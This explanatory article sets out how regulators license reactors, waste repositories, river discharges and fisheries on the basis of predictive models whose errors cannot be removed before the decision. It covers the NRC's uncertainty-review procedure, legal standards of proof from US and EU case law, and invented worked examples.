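# Licensing decisions based on predictive models with irreducible error

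## What is a licensing decision based on a predictive model, and which errors cannot be removed?

A licensing decision is a regulator's choice to permit an activity, permit it with conditions, or refuse it. Activities that need permission include operating a nuclear reactor, building a waste repository, discharging from a factory into a river, and running a large livestock farm. Some statutes call this permission a permit, and others call it a licence.

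Regulators often have to decide on a licence before anyone can observe what they most need to know, such as how often a reactor will have an accident, where buried waste will have travelled after a hundred thousand years, or how much ammonia a farm will emit once it is built. A predictive model is a calculation that estimates such an outcome, and the regulator treats the estimate as evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) routinely uses models this way. *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), a report by an expert committee of the National Research Council on the agency's use of models, says that measuring everything relevant to a decision usually takes too much time and money, and is sometimes technically or ethically impossible.

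Regulators can set some rules without predicting their effects. US pollution laws of the 1970s mostly required factories to match the better-equipped plants in their industry, regardless of the effect on the river, because few models could link a discharge to its effects. The National Research Council considers this approach crude, but regulators still use it where data and models are too weak. When they do rely on a prediction, its errors affect the decision.

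### From application to permit

The applicant builds the model, or pays a consultant to build it, and submits the results. The regulator's staff review the work and compare the predicted value with an acceptance criterion, which is the limit it has to stay under. The regulator then grants the permit, refuses it, or attaches conditions such as extra equipment or monitoring.

US reactor licensing has a well-developed version of these steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages the use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a type of model that uses branching diagrams to trace how equipment failures and human errors could turn a mishap, such as a loss of outside power, into an accident. Adding up the frequencies of all the accident sequences that damage the reactor core gives the core damage frequency, in events per year. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain in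 the NRC's handbook on the errors in such models, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), that the figure to compare with many of the NRC's guidelines is the mean of the calculated range. Besides a good figure, the NRC expects defence in depth (several independent protections, so that one wrong assumption does not lead to harm), a safety margin between the predicted value and the value at which harm is expected, and monitoring afterwards.

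A small invented case makes the errors easier to see. A company wants to build a plant that will release one kilogram a day of a dissolved chemical into a river. A town takes its drinking water from the bank one day's flow downstream, and the limit at the intake is 10 micrograms per litre. The company's model is a single equation:

C = (L / Q) × e^(−kt)

C is the concentration at the intake, L the daily load, Q the river's flow, k the rate at which the chemical decays and t the travel time. With a dry-weather flow of 2 cubic metres per second, a decay rate of 0.3 per day and a travel time of one day, C is 4.3 micrograms per litre. This is less than half the limit, so the permit looks easy to grant.

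### Chance and ignorance

The figure of 4.3 can be wrong because the world varies or because the company doesn't know enough. Engineers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory, and the model represents it with probabilities. River flow is an example. In a drought that halves the flow, the same equation gives 8.6 if the travel time stays fixed, and decades of gauge readings would let the company work out how often such droughts happen. The second kind, epistemic uncertainty, comes from lack of knowledge, including doubt about whether the equation is the right one.

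Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) note in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two often coexist and interact. Wind on a building varies by chance, but engineers estimate the statistics of that variation from past records, so the model of the variation is itself epistemic, as Li and colleagues put it. The same is true of the river, because the statistics of its variation are estimated from past gauge readings.

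Lecture slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe aleatory uncertainty as "irreducible" and epistemic uncertainty as "reducible". The number of times a relief valve will operate before it fails is irreducible in this sense. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or better models, and as aleatory otherwise. Epistemic uncertainty is reducible in both usages, but not always before a decision is due. Irreducible epistemic error is error from lack of knowledge that remains at the deadline because the observations that would remove it cannot be made in time.

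### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty into three kinds, and the division matters because analysts have quite different tools for each.

**Parameter uncertainty** is doubt about the values of a model's inputs. A typical input to a reactor PRA is the failure rate of a pump or valve, which analysts estimate by counting failures among similar components over several years. Most of these failures are fairly rare, so the counts are small. The records can also be ambiguous. For example, a maintenance log may not contain enough detail about a fault to tell whether the pump would still have worked in an accident. The standard treatment is to give each input a probability distribution and carry the distributions through the calculation. In the river case, suppose laboratory tests put the decay rate between 0.1 and 0.5 per day. The predicted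 concentration then lies between 3.5 and 5.2, well under the limit.

**Model uncertainty** is doubt about which of several defensible ways of modelling something is right. The handbook's recurring example is the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps. If the seals lose their cooling they may leak, and a bad enough leak drains coolant from the reactor. Engineers have some data, but they have to interpret it to infer what the seals would do in an accident. Nobody is certain, either, how long equipment would keep working in a room that has lost its cooling. Analysts usually pick one model and then check whether a credible alternative would change the answer. They may also adopt what Drouin and colleagues call a consensus model, which has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used by the relevant experts. Using a consensus model removes the need to argue about alternatives in each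 application, but the model may still be wrong.

The company's equation assumes that the chemical mixes across the whole river before it reaches the town, but effluent can stay close to one bank. If the plume has spread through only a third of the flow by the time it reaches the intake, the concentration triples to 12.9 and the plant breaks the limit. It breaks the limit at every decay rate in the laboratory range, with concentrations from 10.5 to 15.7. The earlier range of 3.5 to 5.2 assumed full mixing, so it did not reflect this possibility. The National Research Council warns that analysts can overlook model uncertainty even when it is much larger than parameter uncertainty.

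**Completeness uncertainty** is doubt about contributors to risk that the model leaves out. Some omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no PRA for earthquakes or for accidents during shutdown, and PRAs typically leave out the effects of ageing and of how well the organisation runs. Analysts can deal with a known omission by extending the model or by a bounding analysis, which uses the worst credible case instead of the expected one. The river company knows that its equation leaves out a storage tank that could overflow in a flood, and it can work out the effect of a full tank overflowing.

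A model can also omit something nobody has thought of. For example, the chemical might react with something in the river mud to form a more poisonous compound. Drouin and colleagues say that no analysis, probabilistic or not, can address an unknown failure mechanism. The NRC relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring instead.

The lines between these kinds are debatable. An analyst could combine the two mixing assumptions in one equation with an adjustable "fraction of the river mixed", which would turn model uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. The National Research Council accepts that this works in theory, but its committee keeps the distinction because someone still has to choose which models to combine and how much weight to give each, and because rival models may be too expensive to run or may not exist.

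### Why the error is still there on the day of the decision

Some accidents are too rare for operating records alone to establish their frequency. Suppose a regulator wanted to use these records to show that an accident happens less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation. If accidents occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T reactor-years is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, that chance must fall to 5 per cent, which takes about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. Five hundred identical reactors would need sixty years to accumulate that record. Analysts therefore estimate the accident frequency from the failure rates of parts, and depend on a model to combine them.

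The forecast period may also be too long. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) had in mind the nuclear waste repository then proposed at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. A small error in the inputs may have no visible effect over the years for which records exist but produce a large deviation over a much longer time. The site can also change, and given enough time some geological change is almost certain. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers compared a model's old forecasts with what had happened since. None of the five models had predicted accurately, either because the modellers had misconceived the system or because conditions had changed unexpectedly. Five cases is a small sample, but the forecasts covered only a tiny fraction of a repository's lifetime, which if anything makes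 the result more worrying.

Sometimes the plant to be licensed has not been built yet, so no one can sample its effluent. The National Research Council observes that even a thorough comparison of a model with present conditions gives only indirect evidence about new ones. New reactor designs raise the same difficulty. Drouin and colleagues mention cooling systems driven by gravity alone, whose behaviour engineers do not completely understand, and digital controls, whose failure modes may be unknown.

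Much of this error is irreducible only at the time of the decision. Releasing dye into the river would show whether a plume stays close to the bank, but the test has to wait for low water. If the permit is due in March and the river is low in August, the mixing error can't be removed before the decision, but it can be by autumn. The decay rate in the real effluent can be measured once the plant is running. Other errors will remain however long the regulator waits. Oreskes and colleagues point out that perfect knowledge of how water moves through a body of rock would require mining the rock out, and that even closely spaced boreholes may alter the flow they are meant to measure. Waiting helps only with errors that later measurements can remove, so those errors are a reason for the regulator to delay the decision or grant a permit it can revisit.

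An error can be large or small whether or not it has been quantified. When the EPA reconsidered its limit for arsenic in drinking water, researchers fitted several models to cancer data from 42 villages in Taiwan. The results showed substantial disagreement between the models at the low doses that mattered most. But every model implied that the risk at the existing limit of 50 micrograms per litre was unacceptable, so the disagreement did not weaken the case for tightening the limit, and in 2001 the agency lowered it to 10. The National Research Council describes this as a case where rule-making went ahead despite the uncertainty.

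Putting a number on an uncertainty can also hide ignorance. In a study of diesel emissions, the EPA needed a probability distribution for the monetary value of a human life. Its analysts took $1 million as the 5th percentile, from a study that had used that figure as the 25th, and $10 million as the 95th, from a study that had used it as the 75th. They then used professional judgement to fit a bell curve with a mean of $5.5 million. The National Research Council offers this as a warning against putting probabilities on everything, since the analysts had a distribution but knew no more than before. By contrast, the poisonous compound in the river mud has no number, and its true contribution may well be zero.

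### Can anyone prove such a model right?

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, and that the common practice of calling models "verified" and "validated" misleads the public. One can prove a statement true only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. A groundwater model isn't a closed system, because its inputs are incomplete, modellers apply measurements from small samples to blocks of rock metres or kilometres across, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions.

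A failed prediction therefore shows that something in the model is wrong, though it may be hard to say what. The model may still be wrong if the prediction succeeds, because different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel. Concluding that the model is right because the data match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A match does provide confirmation, which grows with the number and variety of the observations but is never complete. The authors expect the same to hold for many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models.

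These errors are especially harmful in calibration, the tuning of inputs until a model reproduces known data. Suppose the river company tests its equation on an older outfall and takes its samples in midstream. If the plume there hugs the bank, the midstream samples will be low, and the modeller can match them by raising the decay rate. The model will then fit the samples very well, but its prediction for an intake on that bank will be far too low.

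The usual view is that a permit requires a model that is fit for its purpose, and that the model need not be true. Parker (2020) states this view most carefully, in *Model Evaluation*. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they generally know from the start that the model is false as a description, and trying to confirm it as a whole makes little sense. They can instead test whether it is adequate for a purpose, meaning that a given kind of user, using it in a given way and in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve the goal. By this standard, errors that reliably cancel are not defects. An error of a factor of two is not a defect either if the predicted intake is 4.3 and the only question is whether the intake will stay under 10.

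Oreskes and colleagues objected to an early version of this idea, in which "adequate" meant adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, because it begs the question of whether the regulations are adequate. Their objection is fair, but it concerns the acceptance criterion more than the model, and a legislature or agency can be held accountable for the criterion separately. Parker herself raises a more serious problem. The direct way to test a model's fitness is to use it in a sample of the relevant cases and count the successes, but for a model of drifting radioactive material, that would mean waiting for a reactor breach. Scientists can instead test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there supports the model only weakly.

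So under this reply an applicant has less to show, but the evidence is not much easier to get. The river company has to show, with whatever degree of assurance the law demands, that the true concentration will not exceed the prediction by a factor of more than 2.3 (the ratio of the limit to the predicted value). It does not have to prove that its equation is true. In a plume along the bank, the concentration would be three times the prediction and therefore over the limit.

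## How sure does the law require a regulator to be?

Statutes and regulations set the required degree of assurance, usually without stating a probability. US law requires "reasonable assurance" that a reactor will be safe and a "reasonable expectation" that a waste repository will be. European Union law allows a project that may affect a protected habitat only if no reasonable scientific doubt remains about whether it is harmless. All three standards leave room for a prediction to be wrong, but they differ in who bears the consequences of error that nobody can quantify. The applicant may be refused a permit for a project that would have done no harm, or people and wildlife may be harmed by a project that the model predicted would be safe.

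### Reasonable assurance for reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The NRC's regulations call for "reasonable assurance" that a plant can operate "without endangering the health and safety of the public". Courts have treated the two wordings as interchangeable, according to *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a critical 1980 note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law. The standard does not require "the elimination of all risk". That phrase comes from an NRC memo quoted in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), written for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a US think tank.

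The law also does not require the regulator to apply a numerical limit on risk. In 1986 the NRC adopted quantitative health objectives, which are numerical goals for the risk that a plant adds to the public. It has used them to inform its decisions but has not made them a condition of a licence. When NRC staff drafted a rule for new reactor types that would have made applicants prove they met the objectives, the commissioners rejected that requirement. The late 2024 version of the proposal would have let applicants propose and justify their own measure of risk. White favours this but thinks such a measure could not provide reasonable assurance without dose limits and operating requirements.

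Applicants have mostly met the standard by complying with detailed rules on siting, design and construction. Under the system the 1980 note describes, compliance created a presumption that the plant was safe, which objectors could overcome only by showing that something about the particular plant cast doubt on the rules. The NRC did not have to speculate about problems beyond current technology or data, and it had to respond only to clear evidence of actual danger. Its staff could approve construction with a safety problem unsolved if they reasonably expected a solution before the plant started up.

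Under this system the plant's neighbours bear the risk from error that nobody can quantify. Defence in depth limits how much a single wrong assumption can harm them, but they cannot stop the licence by pointing out that the assumption might be wrong. The note, published soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, argues that the system favours approval, because so much money has been spent on a finished plant that refusing to let it operate becomes very hard. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, had rejected this argument in 1979. Its judges granted that the pressure might be real in some cases but would not presume that the NRC would neglect its duty.

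### Reasonable expectation for waste repositories

A nuclear waste repository has to work for far longer than anyone can test it. The EPA's 1985 standards for long-lived nuclear waste state that proof of a repository's future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". They instead require a reasonable expectation, based on the record before the agency, that the repository will comply. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain require reasonable assurance for the years when workers are handling the waste and reasonable expectation for disposal.

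Those rules describe reasonable expectation as requiring "less than absolute proof". The definition also restricts the applicant, whose analysis may not leave out an important parameter just because it is hard to quantify. The analysis should cover the full range of defensible values and not concentrate on the extremes, so an opponent cannot defeat the application by pointing to the worst value in the range.

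Any remaining error could harm people who may live near the site thousands of years from now. They can't object at the hearing, and nobody can promise that anyone will still be monitoring the site. The regulator compares the prediction with separate limits on radiation dose, and those limits matter as much to these people as the standard of proof.

### No reasonable scientific doubt in protected habitats

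The EU's Habitats Directive protects a network of wildlife sites. Under Article 6(3), a national authority may approve a project only once it has "ascertained that it will not adversely affect the integrity of the site". In *Waddenvereniging and Vogelbeschermingsvereniging* (2004), case C-127/02, which lawyers usually call Waddenzee, the European Court of Justice explained how sure the authority must be.

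In 1999 and 2000 the Dutch government licensed a producers' association to fish for cockles by machine in the Waddenzee, a shallow coastal sea. Two conservation groups sued, claiming that the fishing permanently damaged the seabed and took food from oystercatchers and eider ducks. Most studies did not clearly show significant harm. Dutch policy gave nature the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt was "obvious", so the Dutch court asked whether the directive allowed a licence when there was no obvious doubt, or only when there was no doubt at all.

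The European Court of Justice set two thresholds. An authority must order a full assessment if it cannot exclude a significant effect "on the basis of objective information". After the assessment, it may approve the project only if it has "made certain" that the project will not harm the site's integrity, meaning that "no reasonable scientific doubt remains as to the absence of such effects". Unquantified error therefore counts against the applicant, because a study that fails to find harm is not enough. *In dubio pro natura* (Van Eeckhoutte, 2024) sums up the rule in its title, which means "when in doubt, for nature". The same test later decided the Dutch dispute over nitrogen from livestock farms.

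The standard is less absolute than "made certain" suggests. The directive prescribes no method of assessment, and an effect counts as significant only if it is likely to undermine the site's conservation objectives. A project that fails the test can still go ahead under Article 6(4) if there is no alternative, there are imperative reasons of overriding public interest, and the state compensates for the damage elsewhere in the network. The permissible reasons are narrower if the site holds a priority habitat or species. The judges also accepted that a lawfully approved project may later prove harmful without any error by the authority, in which case a separate duty to prevent deterioration applies under Article 6(2).

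The river company's case could turn out differently under different standards. Its model predicts that the chemical will stay well under the limit, but a plume close to the bank would exceed the limit, and a dye test can't settle the question until August. Suppose the stretch of river is a protected site and a concentration above the limit would harm it. Under Article 6(3) the authority would have to refuse in March, because plumes are known to stay close to one bank and nobody has ruled that out here. A regulator applying reasonable assurance, as the 1980 note describes it, could let construction begin if it reasonably expected the dye test to resolve the question before the plant opened.

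### Zero release: *Baltimore Gas*

When someone challenges a licence in a US court, the judges ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the standard set by the Administrative Procedure Act. They do not rerun the model. The US Supreme Court applied this standard to long-range predictions in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983).

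The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. Every reactor produces waste that somebody must store, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up a table of the typical effects of producing a year's fuel and disposing of the waste, and told its licensing boards to use it for every plant. The NRC assumed that solid waste would never escape once it was sealed in a bed of salt several hundred metres down. The table therefore showed no effect from long-term storage, so storage could never count against an individual reactor.

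The NRC admitted that it could not be sure of this and called the evidence that anyone would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". A geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging might let water into the repository, which could then dissolve the waste and carry it to the surface. NRC staff modelled the flow of contaminated water and concluded that the consequences of all but the most improbable events would be small. At the U.S. Supreme Court's hearing, counsel explained that groundwater usually moves so slowly that the waste would be diluted and largely decayed on arrival, and that even the most exposed person would receive a dose roughly equal to natural background radiation. The D.C. Circuit had nevertheless struck the rule down, because a fixed zero meant that the uncertainty could never affect a licensing decision.

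The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0 for three reasons. The NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose and was studying the choice of disposal site in separate proceedings. The zero was one line in a table that overstated other effects, since the NRC had assumed that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. The NRC was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

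The second reason is the weakest. An overestimate of the gas that escapes early offsets a later leak only if the overestimate is at least as large as the leak, and the NRC could not verify how large or how likely a later leak would be. Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, had complained that the agency was using a table of numbers to hide a decision to keep licensing reactors, although he too found it "virtually inconceivable" that the table should decide an individual licence.

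The judgment is also narrow. The justices asked only whether the NRC had considered the relevant factors, disclosed the uncertainties and given a rational explanation. An agency can pass that test with a model that later turns out to be wrong. The justices never had to find that the zero-release assumption was correct, because no party seriously disputed that the probabilities favoured it.

### Worst-case assumptions: *Maine Lobstermen*

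In *Baltimore Gas*, the agency had made an optimistic assumption about one part of its prediction. Forty years later, the D.C. Circuit reviewed an agency's worst-case assumptions in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023).

The National Marine Fisheries Service licenses lobster fishing in US federal waters. Under the Endangered Species Act, it must also judge whether the fishery is "not likely to jeopardize" the North Atlantic right whale, whose population was recently estimated at 368. Between 2010 and 2018, the Service recorded two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement in fishing rope that it could trace to the United States. It estimated that the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries kill about 46 whales a decade, roughly twenty times the documented rate.

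Much of that gap has a scientific basis. Researchers estimate that people find fewer than half of all right whale carcasses, and most documented entanglements cannot be traced to a country. But the Service also had to decide how many of the untraced and unseen deaths to attribute to US gear, and it chose half, although most of the traceable deaths had happened in Canada. It said it would generally choose the value implying the higher risk, and acknowledged that the worst-case figures in its population forecast "very likely overestimate" the chance of decline. It said Congress had told it to give the species the benefit of the doubt, but that instruction came from a 1979 committee report and does not appear in the statute.

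The D.C. Circuit held that the Service could not apply a general presumption in favour of the whale, because "likely" in the Endangered Species Act means "more likely than not". The judges observed that Congress knows how to require caution, as it did in the Clean Air Act, which calls for "an adequate margin of safety". The history of the Endangered Species Act also supported their reading. The Act originally barred agencies from jeopardising a species at all, and the Supreme Court relied on that wording to stop a dam that had already cost $100 million, in order to save a small fish called the snail darter. Congress then added "likely" in 1979, so that agencies had to ensure only that their actions were not likely to jeopardise a species.

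The judges used the term "brute uncertainty" for cases where the Service cannot attach even a rough probability to the outcomes. The Service then lacks a clear and substantial basis for predicting the effect, so it must leave the effect out of its assessment, and the species bears all of the unquantified error. This is almost the exact reverse of Waddenzee, under which a European authority must refuse a project if scientists have serious grounds for concern but cannot say how probable the harm is.

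The law journal article *Turning Tides* argues that the ruling prevents the Service from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. That seems too strong, since the judges promised deference to predictions that the Service makes without a presumption in the whale's favour. They did not decide whether attributing half of the deaths to US gear was unreasonable. They struck down the assessment because they could not tell what the Service would have assumed without that presumption. The criticism has more force where data are so poor that any estimate depends mostly on assumptions, because the Service may then have to disregard an effect that it has good reason to worry about.

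### If harm cannot be excluded, should the regulator refuse?

The precautionary argument has three premises. A regulator should not permit serious harm to something the law protects. If nobody can bound the model's error, the regulator cannot rule out such harm. Refusing the permit avoids that harm. If all three are true, the regulator should refuse.

The first premise is a choice of values that a legislature is entitled to make. The Habitats Directive puts the integrity of a protected site ahead of ordinary economic interests, though Article 6(4) lets an overriding public interest prevail. The premise is weaker where the legislature has not made the choice. The D.C. Circuit objected that the fisheries experts had made it themselves, when their task was to advise on the science.

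The second premise depends on what "exclude" means. If it means ruling out every conceivable harm, no project can pass. Nobody can prove that the river company's chemical will not react with something in the mud to form a poison, and an opponent could say the same of any discharge into a river. The D.C. Circuit made a similar objection when it warned that many valuable activities would have to stop if uncertainty alone justified a veto.

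Defenders of precaution can reply that the doubt must be reasonable. *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on rulings by the EU's Court of First Instance (then the lower of its two main courts), reports that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk "founded on mere conjecture". Authorities do not need conclusive evidence that the risk is real, but they need a scientific assessment of how probable and how serious the harm would be. Those rulings concerned measures authorities had imposed, so they apply to permits only by analogy. The word "reasonable" in the Waddenzee test makes a similar distinction. In the river case, doubt about the plume is reasonable because it rests on a known mechanism, and a dye test could confirm or dispel it. The poison in the mud is conjecture until someone finds a chemical reason to expect it.

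This reply answers the charge that precaution forbids everything, but it leaves out mechanisms that nobody has thought of. They cannot give rise to a reasonable doubt, because nobody can state the doubt. Even under the strictest of the three standards, the protected site therefore bears the risk from the unknown part of completeness uncertainty, and an authority that meets the standard still needs a way to respond if harm appears later.

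The third premise often fails because refusal has consequences too. As the D.C. Circuit put it, "worst-case scenarios lie on all sides". If the new fishing gear did not work, the fishery might have to close for good and thousands of people could lose their jobs. Protecting one species can also endanger another. For reactors, an NRC appeal board suggested in 1977 comparing the health effects of a proposed nuclear plant with those of a coal plant, a comparison that makes sense only if refusing the reactor might mean burning more coal. The premise is most plausible in cases like the cockle fishery, where refusal costs a season's income and the alleged damage to the seabed is permanent.

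The argument works when a legislature has decided what to protect, someone can give a scientific reason for the doubt, and the harm from refusing is smaller or easier to reverse. It does not work for every licence. In the United States, an agency that relies on it must also find support in the statute, and recent rulings have made that more important.

### US rulings on deference since 2024

For forty years US courts followed the Chevron doctrine, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which courts cited more than 400 times in the following six months (Craig, *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, 2025). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) points out that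 the justices kept deferential review for an agency's findings of fact, its policymaking and any discretion Congress has given it. A prediction about leaking waste or dying whales is much closer to a finding of fact than to a reading of a statute.

An early test came in August 2024, when the D.C. Circuit decided *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*. The EPA had estimated the cancer risk from low exposures to ethylene oxide, an industrial gas, so that it could limit emissions. Its analysts selected data on exposed people, built several statistical models and used the one they judged to fit best. Texas's environmental agency had a rival model that put the risk about 3,000 times lower, according to *The Chevron Doctrine’s Gone, but the APA Lives On*, on the legal news site JD Supra.

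The judges upheld the EPA's model unanimously. *Some Evidence That Deference To Agency Technical Decisions May Survive Loper-Bright* (2025), an article by the US law firm Foley Hoag, quotes them as giving the agency "an extreme degree of deference" on scientific data in its field, especially on statistics and modelling. They did not mention *Loper Bright*. According to the MGKF Litigation Blog, they checked each step of the analysis to see whether the agency had "departed from a rational course". A court using this method will catch an agency that ignores a rival model, but it won't decide which model is more accurate.

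The Supreme Court then strengthened deference in environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), telling courts to give agencies substantial deference under NEPA, including on predictions. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) traces this to *Baltimore Gas* but argues that the majority went further by extending the deference to nearly every choice in such a review, including its scope. NEPA only requires agencies to study the consequences of what they approve, so courts have more to enforce under a statute that sets a substantive limit, such as the Endangered Species Act.

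Judges now have more control over the instructions behind a calculation, but none of these rulings makes them more willing to second-guess the calculation itself. In *Maine Lobstermen*, the Service argued that the statute was silent on how to handle uncertain data and cited *Baltimore Gas* to support its choice. The judges treated this as a question of what the statute meant and rejected the Service's reading, even though Chevron was still in force. After *Loper Bright*, an agency in that position has an even weaker claim to deference. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, credits *Loper Bright* for *Iowa v. Wright*, a September 2025 ruling in which another appeals court threw out a change to the formula that converts electric cars' energy use into a petrol equivalent. If that account is right, courts can reject even a technical formula when the dispute is about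 what Congress allowed the agency to count.

An agency therefore needs statutory wording that permits it to resolve doubt in favour of safety. The EPA has such wording for air quality, "an adequate margin of safety". The NRC probably does too, because "adequate protection" leaves the agency to judge how much protection is enough. The fisheries service had no such wording in its statute and could point only to a sentence in a committee report.

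## How do regulators review the uncertainty in an applicant's model?

Courts mostly leave the calculation to the agency, so the agency's own staff do most of the checking. The NRC's written procedure for this is NUREG-1855, first issued in 2009, which Drouin and colleagues revised in 2017. The NRC produced it because the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, recommended in 2003 that the agency explain how to carry out uncertainty analyses. It is for plant owners who use a PRA to support a request, such as a change to safety equipment, and for the staff who decide on the request.

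### The four steps of the NRC procedure

The review usually starts with what the model leaves out. Suppose a plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) does not cover fires. The owner can add fires to the model, or narrow the request so that it affects no equipment used against fires. The owner can also argue that fires matter too little to change the decision, which engineers call screening. If the argument uses a bounding analysis, staff check that it assumes the worst credible outcome, does not understate how likely that outcome is, and still shows a negligible effect on the result. Staff will probably reject an application that omits a relevant hazard without a good argument of this kind.

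The owner then carries the uncertainty in the inputs through the calculation to get a mean. The mean is easy to get wrong when several inputs rest on the same data. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical valves both fail, and the records show that the failure rate for this type of valve is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 1,000. Squaring the average rate, 5 in 1,000, gives 25 in a million. But both valves have the same rate, so the correct figure is the average of 1 in a million and 81 in a million, which is 41 in a million. This link between inputs is called the "state-of-knowledge correlation", and staff expect owners to show either that they have included it or that it does not affect the result.

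The third step is to test the result under alternative modelling assumptions. The owner lists the assumptions that other engineers could reasonably have made differently and identifies those that could change the decision, which the NRC calls "key". To rule many of them out quickly, the analyst assumes that every component affected by the disputed assumption is certain to fail, and runs the model again. If the result is still comfortably within the guideline, no other assumption about those components could raise it above the guideline. Otherwise, the analyst recalculates with each credible alternative. When the mean is already at or over the guideline, staff treat every relevant assumption as key.

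Finally, the owner has to justify the application given the findings of the first three steps. How much justification staff expect depends on how close the result is to the guideline.

### The four regimes

Drouin and colleagues sort applications into four regimes.

| Regime | Mean result | Typical staff review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About a tenth of the guideline or less | Check the monitoring plan and any relevant peer-review findings; generally no audit |
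| 2 | Within about a factor of ten of the guideline, but not challenging it | Study the peer-review findings more closely; audit unlikely |
| 3 | Slightly below or slightly above the guideline | Expect extra protective measures; probably audit the PRA |
| 4 | Clearly above the guideline | Usually refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

Staff use the mean to assign an application to a regime. If the mean falls in Regime 2 and the 95th percentile falls in Regime 3, they treat the application as Regime 2.

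Staff ask for more evidence when a predicted value is close to the guideline, because a smaller error could reverse the decision. If the prediction is a tenth of the guideline, the true value could be nine times the prediction and still be below the guideline, but if the prediction is 90 per cent of the guideline, a true value 12 per cent higher would exceed it.

A total risk near the guideline can also be misleading. Owners usually have to add up the risks from equipment faults, fires, earthquakes and other hazards, and some of the models they use are much more cautious than others. Fire models, for example, do not always account for every system that could limit the damage, so a total near the guideline may reflect cautious fire modelling more than a dangerous plant. Staff want to see each hazard's contribution as well as the total.

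A more serious problem is that staff decide how closely to review a model partly from the model's own results. Leaving out a source of risk lowers the calculated result, so the omission can put an application in Regime 1, where it gets a light review. The screening step and the peer review protect against this only if somebody knows about the omission.

### A change that passes with one seal model and fails with another

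The numerical guidelines for many such requests come from the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions*, usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. It applies to light-water reactors, the ordinary water-cooled type, whose owners want to change the design or operation that the NRC has approved. NUREG-1855 refers to the 2011 revision. The NRC issued Revision 3 in January 2018, with more guidance on defence in depth and the same limits on core damage frequency:

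- The NRC normally accepts an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) per year.
- It considers an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per year if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴.
- It does not normally consider an increase above 10⁻⁵ per year.

The guide sets separate limits, ten times lower, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early. Meeting the numerical limits satisfies only one of the guide's five principles. The change must also comply with current regulations, be consistent with defence in depth, maintain safety margins and come with a monitoring plan.

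Here is an invented example. A plant has a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, and its owner wants to retire an old backup pump. If normal cooling to the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps fails, the backup pump cools them instead. Normal cooling fails about once in 200 years, and the backup pump has almost always worked. Without it, the seals would go uncooled about 0.005 times a year. The owner's model gives uncooled seals a 5 per cent chance of leaking badly, and the emergency water supply a 2 per cent chance of failing to make up the loss. The increase in core damage frequency is

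0.005 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

The total rises to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The change passes, and the result is in Regime 2.

The reviewer asks about the seals. If they always leaked badly, the increase would be 10⁻⁴, far above the guideline, so the quick test cannot rule the issue out. Some engineers interpret the seal tests differently and put the chance of a bad leak at 20 per cent, which gives an increase of 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is still twice the highest value the NRC would normally consider, so the seal model is a key assumption.

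One option is to question whether the rival model is credible. A rival model counts only if it has a sound technical basis that the relevant specialists would broadly accept. If the owner has used a consensus model that the NRC has accepted for this kind of application, the reviewer does not have to consider rival models. The NRC approved one such model for Westinghouse pump seals in 2003. But the approval covers a particular use, so it would not help an owner whose seals have a new design.

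The reviewer can also ask for better evidence. Suppose new tests lower the rival figure from 20 to 8 per cent. The increase becomes 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the guideline but close enough that staff would probably want to audit the model.

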